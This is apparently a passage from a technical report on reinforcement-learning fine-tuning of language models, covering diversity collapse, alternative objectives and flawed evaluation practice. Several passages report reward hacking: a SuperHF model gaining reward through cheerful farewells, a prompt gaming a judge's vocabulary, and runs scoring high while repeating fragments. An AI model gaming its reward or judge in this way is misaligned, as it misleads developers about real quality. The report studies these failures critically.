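$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the reference model's chance. This is always higher than $p$ if the problem is neither impossible nor certain for the reference model. The optimum therefore has a higher pass@k than the reference model for every $k$. A policy that scores worse over many attempts on its training problems must have missed the optimum, and on new problems it may simply have generalised badly. A better algorithm could help with either.

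The training path can explain part of the miss. Suppose a policy chooses among three responses, with one adjustable score for each. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is wrong. If a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.4 and each correct response has an advantage of 0.6. Plain policy gradient raises each correct response's score in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. After one step of size 1, the first correct response goes from 3 times as likely as the second to about 3.4 times, although the two are equally good.

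With a KL penalty, perfect optimisation would eventually bring the odds back to 3. A run that stops early, or has no penalty, can keep the distortion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this kind of collapse to the objective of maximising average reward. But its argument also depends on how the odds between outcomes change during learning, since average reward alone does not favour one correct answer over several.

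Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a real network may be unable to represent the optimum at all. It then has to choose among imperfect policies. His example has three correct responses and two wrong ones, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 for the correct ones and 0.25 for each wrong one. The last two columns below give the average reward minus the KL penalty:

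| Policy | Correct 1 | Correct 2 | Correct 3 | Wrong | Objective, $\beta = 0.1$ | Objective, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| Concentrated | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.858 | 0.919 |

The varied policy scores higher at the larger $\beta$. As $\beta$ shrinks, a small gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of variety, so the concentrated policy scores higher at the smaller $\beta$. A policy that can only approximate the optimum may therefore collapse onto one correct answer.

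In Kirk and colleagues' experiments, a larger KL penalty lowered both performance and the diversity of summaries for the same post. This also fits the theory badly, because a large enough penalty should bring the optimal policy back towards the SFT model and its diversity. Their trained policies must have been some way from the optimum, so $\beta$ was not a reliable control for diversity.

### Changing the objective

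If the optimum itself is the problem, the remedy is to aim for a different one. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model finds unlikely. To make two equally good responses equally likely, the rarer one needs an extra reward of

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{common response})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rare response})}$$

If one is nine times as likely as the other and $\beta$ is 0.1, the bonus is about 0.22. The reported output is more varied, with no loss of quality, on language tasks and molecule design.

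Pan and colleagues instead maximise entropy while requiring the average reward to stay at least as high as under the standard objective. This method, QEMPO, drops the reference model. A variant, QEMPO-KL, keeps it. They compared both with the standard objective and with Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method from *Diverse Preference Learning*, which gives the entropy part of the KL penalty its own weight. These are their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model trained on preference pairs, with GPT-4o scoring quality out of 10:

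| Method | Diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.5 | 7.67 |
| Standard objective | 38.0 | 7.80 |
| SPL | 37.2 | 6.71 |
| QEMPO | 39.2 | 7.84 |
| QEMPO-KL | 39.7 | 7.31 |

QEMPO has the best quality in this table, QEMPO-KL has the most diversity, and the starting model lies between them on both. These three form the Pareto frontier, so the choice among them depends on how the user weighs quality against diversity. The standard objective is not on the frontier because QEMPO does better on both metrics, and SPL is worst on both.

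QEMPO's lead in quality is only 0.04, no larger than the variation between runs, but its lead in diversity is clear. However, the comparison includes just one value of $\beta$ for the standard objective, and another value might have been closer to the frontier. SPL did much better on the two Qwen models, where it was more diverse than the standard objective at about the same quality, so its poor result here doesn't show that the method is bad in general.

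Diversity terms can also cause problems. When Pan and colleagues trained on mathematics with fresh samples, rewarding entropy in all responses made the reward collapse, because the policy could also earn the bonus by giving varied wrong answers. They fixed this by applying the term only to correct responses. Pass@1 then stayed about the same as under the standard objective, and success over many attempts improved, most on hard problems.

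Even the ordinary KL penalty can protect variety if the reference model is varied and good enough. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared a strong penalty with replay, which trains again on correct solutions found earlier in the run. On a planning task called PantryPlan, the penalty gave more diversity (0.93 against 0.56) and more success within eight attempts (82.5% against 79.7%). On MathIR, it also gave more diversity, but success was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for replay. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation: staying close to the base model preserves useful variety if that model is capable, but hinders learning if it is weak.

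The direct way to balance helpfulness and harmlessness is to train a separate reward model for each and maximise a weighted sum, $r_{\text{help}} + w\,r_{\text{harm}}$, where a higher $r_{\text{harm}}$ means a safer response. Each weight $w$ gives a different best policy, and trying several weights traces out a frontier. The developer can instead set a minimum level of safety as a constraint, and training adjusts $w$ until the policy meets it. Using separate reward models makes the trade-off explicit, whereas a single reward model leaves it implicit in the labellers' choices.

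Suppose a refusal scores 0 for help and 1 for safety, a full answer to a risky request scores 1 and 0, and a careful partial answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. With equal weights, the partial answer has the highest total, at 1.6 compared with 1 for each of the others. But if the policy never samples a partial answer, PPO can't reinforce it, and changing the weights only shifts the policy between refusing and fully complying.

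## Why gains are often measured only on the trained metric

A reward curve does not show lost skills, narrower answers or overconfidence, so these need separate tests. Papers on new training methods often report little beyond the score used in training and a few closely related benchmarks.

### The cost of measuring anything else

PPO has to score every response it learns from, so each run produces a full record of the reward without extra work, whereas human ratings cost money every time. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) had three people rate each sampled text and paid them at least $15 an hour. If one rating takes two minutes, three cost $1.50, and rating 200 responses costs $300. Comparing 20 settings this way would cost $6,000, even with only one run per setting. Human ratings are also noisy. When the same team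 asked three people which of two sentences they preferred, agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Using a language model as a judge costs much less than using human raters, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the reward model. If both overrate long answers, a policy that has learned to write long answers will score well on both. Wahi describes a case from prompt optimisation in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured, and the system's precision at identifying defects had not changed. PPO could similarly train a policy to use wording that the reward model favours, and a judge with similar biases would confirm the gain.

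Some papers also have a good reason to focus on the reward. If the question is whether a new algorithm maximises a given score better than PPO, the score is the right evidence. But a higher score does not show that the resulting model is better to use.

### What recent papers on PPO measure

Four papers from 2026 illustrate the usual choice of metrics. Three appear earlier in this report. The fourth, *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), changes which updates PPO clips in order to control entropy.

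| Paper | What it studies | Main results reported |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | A limit on absolute changes in probability | AIME 2024 accuracy, training speed and stability |
| *Best Practice Critic Optimization* | A more stable critic | For mathematics: training reward, response length, AIME 2025 accuracy and the critic's explained variance |
| *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* | Clipping based on entropy | For PPO: accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and DAPO500 |
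| Wei and colleagues | PPO against GRPO at different batch sizes | Accuracy on mathematics and terminal tasks, GPU-hours |

All four test on problems outside the training set, so they go beyond the training reward. But these problems mostly resemble the training tasks, and their answers are easy to check. A model could do well on every accuracy measure in the table and still have become worse at translation or more confident in its wrong answers.

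Both versions of clipping in the entropy paper beat PPO on all three benchmarks, but the smallest gain, on AIME 2024, is only 0.41 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the gain is about an eighth of a problem. The three benchmarks also measure much the same ability, so winning on all three is weaker evidence than winning on three unrelated benchmarks would be.

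Accuracy can even hide differences within a single task. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code, using different selections of tests for the reward. Two selections led to almost identical success rates, 61.7% and 61.6%. However, the balance between programs that gave wrong answers and programs that exceeded their resource limits clearly depended on the selection of tests.

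### An early attempt to beat PPO on two kinds of metric

Ramamurthy and colleagues built a seven-task benchmark to avoid relying on one score. The tasks include news summaries, translation, dialogue and continuing a film review in a positive tone. Each task has metrics for how well the model does what it was asked and at least one for how natural the text is. The team also released RL4LMs, a software library for fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning, and proposed an alternative to PPO called Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO).

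NLPO is PPO with a restricted vocabulary. At each step, NLPO uses a recent copy of the policy to rank the possible tokens, and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than 0.9. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, it keeps the first three and sets the last one's probability to zero. NLPO updates the copy at intervals, so the restriction changes as the policy learns, while the KL penalty still discourages the policy from moving away from the starting model.

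On film reviews, the task metric is a sentiment score, and higher is better. The naturalness metric is perplexity under GPT-2, and lower is better:

| Set-up | Sentiment, PPO | Sentiment, NLPO | Perplexity, PPO | Perplexity, NLPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.602 | 0.611 | 33.82 | 33.83 |
| After supervised training | 0.626 | 0.620 | 35.05 | 34.82 |
| Reward model trained on 10% of the data | 0.598 | 0.599 | 35.93 | 33.54 |
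| No KL penalty | 0.838 | 0.858 | 41.90 | 41.43 |
| Discount factor of 1 | 0.651 | 0.624 | 41.04 | 43.72 |

NLPO does better than PPO on both metrics in two rows, PPO does better on both in one, and the results are split in two. The row where PPO does better on both uses a discount factor of 1, as does most later work on language models. The standard set-up here used 0.95.

The results over all tasks favour NLPO more strongly. After supervised training, it beat PPO on all seven tasks by automatic metrics, and on all five tasks that people rated. However, each automatic result averages several metrics, so film reviews count as a win for NLPO even though PPO had the higher sentiment score after supervised training. The human ratings are better evidence because people judged both quality and fluency.

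Human ratings also showed that the automatic metrics were misleading on one task, writing a sentence that uses a given set of concepts. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training improved those metrics but not the human ratings. Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from reward hacking that the automatic metrics did not detect.

### A large comparison with a small judge

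Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared PPO with more than a dozen other methods in over 3,500 training runs. They fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Each method got the same compute budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the best version of each with the SFT model on 200 prompts. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

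| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO with fresh samples | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Imitating the best of several responses | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |

PPO is outside the top group on both tasks. Its hyperparameter search covered the learning rate, the KL coefficient and the sampling temperature, but left out lambda and the critic's learning rate. A badly trained critic explains many of PPO's failures, so PPO was at a disadvantage even though each method got the same number of trials. The ranking is still useful to someone choosing a method with only a small search.

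Spangher and colleagues found that some methods earned high reward while repeating identical outputs, which they saw when they compared the reward curves with the win rates. One of their examples of bad output is a summary that just repeats the fragment "increa". They used reward and word overlap with a reference text to choose which runs to examine further, so the trained metric also influenced the final comparison.

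### How much a noisy judge hides

With 200 prompts and a true win rate near 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/200}$, or about 3.5 percentage points. This accounts only for random variation in the choice of prompts and in the models' answers. GRPO's 17-point lead over PPO on summaries is much larger than this error. Its 9-point lead in dialogue is less than two standard errors of the difference, if the errors in the two win rates are independent.

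The judge adds another problem, because Spangher and colleagues estimated that it was right only 70% of the time. Suppose a model truly writes the better response on a share $w$ of prompts. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the measured win rate is

$$w_{\text{measured}} = 0.7w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.3 + 0.4w$$

A true win rate of 60% is therefore measured as 54%. The lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 4, while the standard error stays at 3.5 points. With a perfect judge, 200 prompts would give about an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point lead at the usual 5% significance level. With this judge, the chance is about 20%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 1,200 prompts.

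Reversing the formula gives an estimate of the true win rate. PPO's 58% on summaries becomes 70%, but the standard error grows to almost 9 points. GRPO's 75% becomes an impossible 112.5%, because even a model that always wrote the better response should win only 70% of the time with such a judge.

Luck could explain part of the excess. The judge may also have been more accurate when the difference in quality was large. More worryingly, its errors may have favoured GRPO's style. The policy, the reward model and the judge all came from the Gemma family, so they could share biases, but the study did not test this. Using more prompts would reduce random error but not a shared bias.

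### Gains that stay on the training task

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, gives a clearer picture of how far gains spread. The study trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, using shared software for all methods. PPO is available in the software but is not among the eight methods in the main comparison, so the results bear on PPO only indirectly. The first three columns below give accuracy for 1.5-billion-parameter models, in per cent:

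| Method | GSM8K | MATH (harder problems) | General benchmarks | GSM8K, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.2 | – | 59.3 | 75.8 |
| GRPO variant | 58.0 | 26.6 | 59.5 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.0 | 59.1 | 76.4 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.6 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.5 | 59.2 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.7 | 59.0 | 85.8 |

The methods Li compares differ by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general benchmarks. Li reports that SimPO rose from last place to second on MATH. That change means little, because the standard error of a single score on MATH's 5,000 problems is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods.

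No method moved the average score on the general benchmarks by more than 0.3 points from the starting model's, so training on GSM8K did not damage the abilities they test. But these benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, so they don't measure whether the model's own writing became longer or more repetitive.

Model size changed the ranking much more. SimPO was the worst method in the table at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Much of its lead at the larger size came from following the requested answer format. SimPO scored 4.9 points higher under strict format rules than when the grader accepted other formats, while SFT scored 3.9 points lower. Under the flexible rules, SimPO would score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%, which shrinks SimPO's lead from more than 9 points to about 0.6.

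Li separately compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. ORPO, which combines preference training with SFT, had the best average, 4.1 points above DPO, but the difference did not meet the corrected significance threshold.

Li's experiment is too small to support the conclusion that changes to the loss function add only about one point. DPO's results had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If a variant's results varied as much, its true lead would have to exceed 5 points for an 80% chance of passing the threshold. The variants also ran at their published default settings. A more cautious conclusion is that large, easy gains over DPO are rare.

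### Luck in training and luck in testing

Li also found a software error that made supposedly different seeds process the data in the same order. Before the fix, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds, which looked like perfect stability. The average after the fix was 49.08%.

A finished model's score can vary considerably when the same test is repeated, because the model samples its answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each, and accuracy on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, varied by up to 15 points. They recommend at least ten seeds for benchmarks this small. Averaging over seeds removes most of the sampling noise, but the score still depends on a small set of problems and may reflect a lucky training run.

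Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. They got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a wider spread than any effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret. This was supervised training, so the spread may differ under PPO.

They also give a formula for the number of training runs each method needs:

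$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect with 90% probability at the 5% significance level. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes 11 runs per method, and detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes 40.

Other tasks are far less noisy. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation over three seeds was at most about 0.5 points for the 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 for the 7-billion-parameter ones. Detecting a one-point difference takes about 6 runs per method if $\sigma$ is 0.5, about 21 if it is 1, and about 400 if it is as large as the Greek model's. A team therefore needs a pilot study on its own task to estimate $\sigma$, though three runs give only a rough estimate.

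Small samples also need stricter thresholds. Wei and colleagues count a lead only if it exceeds two standard errors of the difference. With three seeds per method, one of two equally good methods would still appear to lead about 12% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. The mathematics experiments include 18 comparisons between GRPO and a version of PPO, which would produce about two false leads on average if all the methods were equally good. The pattern across batch sizes is more reliable than any single lead.

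### Gains over a baseline that never worked

Some published gains disappear when others repeat the test. The Open-RS models, made by training a small reasoning model with reinforcement learning, were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested them under common conditions and found no significant improvement. On AIME 2024, the starting model averaged 28.7% and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

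Another reinforcement-learning model, DeepScaleR, kept a clear lead on AIME 2025, scoring 30.3% against its starting model's 22.3%. It scored 37.0% on AIME 2024. Some other gains appeared only on AIME 2024. The 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO scored 28.0% on that test and its base model 20.7%, but on AIME 2025 they scored 8.8% and 8.7%.

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is risky for the same reason. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same model's accuracy change by up to 8 points between computing clusters. Switching to a different testing program lowered another model's AIME score from 22.2% to 17.7%. A comparison should therefore run both methods through the same test on the same system.

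*SuperHF*, a student project by Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford, shows why metrics beyond reward are worth having. It fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring of 32 responses to each prompt, and the model's reward rose steadily. The new method easily beat the PPO baseline on reward, but the baseline was broken. Its reward did not rise in any of nine short runs, and its outputs often turned into repeated fragments.

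The team also ran three tests of alignment:

| Model | Helpful | Honest | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.627 | 0.770 | 0.638 |
| SuperHF | 0.559 | 0.705 | 0.534 |
| PPO | 0.576 | 0.754 | 0.655 |

SuperHF did worse than the starting model on all three, and worse than a PPO baseline that had barely learned anything. It had learned to raise its reward by ending answers with cheerful farewells. Chatain and colleagues reported all of this and suspected overfitting to the reward model. Their comparison is weak evidence of how SuperHF would do against a working PPO baseline.

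### Comparing methods at different amounts of drift

The film-review results show another easy way to get a false win. Removing the KL penalty raised PPO's sentiment score from 0.602 to 0.838, but also raised perplexity from 33.8 to 41.9. A new method tested without the penalty could therefore appear to beat standard PPO by 0.236, about 26 times NLPO's lead in the standard set-up. The new method need not be any better than PPO, because PPO makes the same gain when it is allowed to drift further from the original model.

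Plotting quality against KL divergence from the original model shows how much a new method's lead depends on which PPO checkpoint it is compared with. Suppose PPO's win rate is 56% at a divergence of 5, 61% at 10 and 59% at 20, and a new method reaches 62% at 20. Its lead is 6 points over the first PPO checkpoint, 3 points at equal divergence and 1 point over PPO's best result. Comparing each method's best checkpoint, chosen on separate prompts, suits someone who wants the best model, while comparing at equal divergence suits someone who wants to stay close to the original.

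Gao and colleagues' comparison of PPO with best-of-n sampling showed that equal divergence is an imperfect standard, so it helps to also plot the independent measure of quality against the reward.

The divergence must be defined the same way for both methods. An average of 0.02 per token adds up to 2 over a response of 100 tokens and 20 over a response of 1,000, so if one paper reports the average and another the total, the numbers are not comparable. The comparison should also use the same reference model, prompts and sampling temperature for both policies.

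### The odds of a clean sweep

Even in a fair comparison, one method rarely leads on every metric. If a new method and the baseline are equally good and are compared on five independent metrics, the new method has a $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32, chance of leading on all five and a 31 in 32 chance of leading on at least one. Researchers who can choose the metric after seeing the results can therefore nearly always report a win.

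Even a method that really is better will often fail to win on every metric. If it has an 80% chance of coming out ahead on each one, it leads on all of five metrics only 33% of the time, and on all of ten metrics only 11%. So losing on one metric in a long table is weak evidence against a method, especially when the difference is within the noise.

Metrics are seldom independent in practice. Scores on three mathematics benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so improving on all three is easier and less informative than if they were independent. Improving on mathematics, translation, safety and variety together would be much more informative, but those qualities are also the most likely to conflict.

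Wei and colleagues list Open Reasoner Zero among methods with a critic. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe its 7-billion-parameter version as the only reinforcement-learning model that consistently beat the instruction-tuned model across all benchmarks, but their table shows it ahead on five of six. The exception is Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, where it scored 31.6% and the instruction-tuned model scored 34.9%.

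### A fairer test

For a better comparison, the team writes a plan before it sees any results. It names one main metric, lists the qualities that must not get much worse, and sets a tolerable loss for each. This keeps the team from choosing a metric because the results look favourable, without requiring improvement on every metric.

The tests have to be large enough to detect the losses that matter. Suppose the plan allows a loss of 2 points on safety. If the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, a measured difference of zero is still compatible with a loss of almost 7 points, so "no significant loss" would mean only that the test was too small. Ruling out a 2-point loss requires a standard error of about 1 point or less.

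Kirouane and Petrocheilos used a plan of this kind when they added reinforcement learning to their Greek model to repair three faults left by supervised training. The share of answers without the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5%, and answers stopped leaking into the reasoning. The model also obeyed requests to reason in English more often, by 9.1 points, but they reported this as a miss because it fell short of their target. A control run with random rewards did not produce the format and leakage improvements, so those came from the reward and not simply from more training.

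The team tunes both methods equally, including PPO's critic, then trains again with the chosen settings and new seeds. It uses a pilot study to find out how many seeds it needs.

Saving checkpoints throughout each run makes it possible to plot reward and quality against KL divergence without extra training. A few runs with different KL coefficients would show whether the curve depends on the penalty. Having people evaluate every checkpoint would be expensive, but an automatic judge can score them all while people check a selection.

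The judge should come from a different model family than the reward model and see the responses in random order. Its accuracy should also be checked against human choices for each method separately. Suppose people prefer PPO's responses to the SFT model's on 60% of prompts, and the same is true of a new method. If the judge picks the new method's response in 80% of the cases where people prefer it and 40% of the cases where they don't, it reports a win rate of 64%. If those rates are 70% and 30% for PPO, it reports 54%. The judge agrees with people 72% of the time for the new method and 70% for PPO, so its overall accuracy is nearly the same for both even though it produces a false 10-point gap between them.

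A fair test is therefore expensive. Twenty tuning trials and five final seeds for each of two methods require 50 training runs, and human ratings add to the cost. A team that can afford only ten runs can still publish a useful result if it limits its claim to the model size, task and settings it tested.
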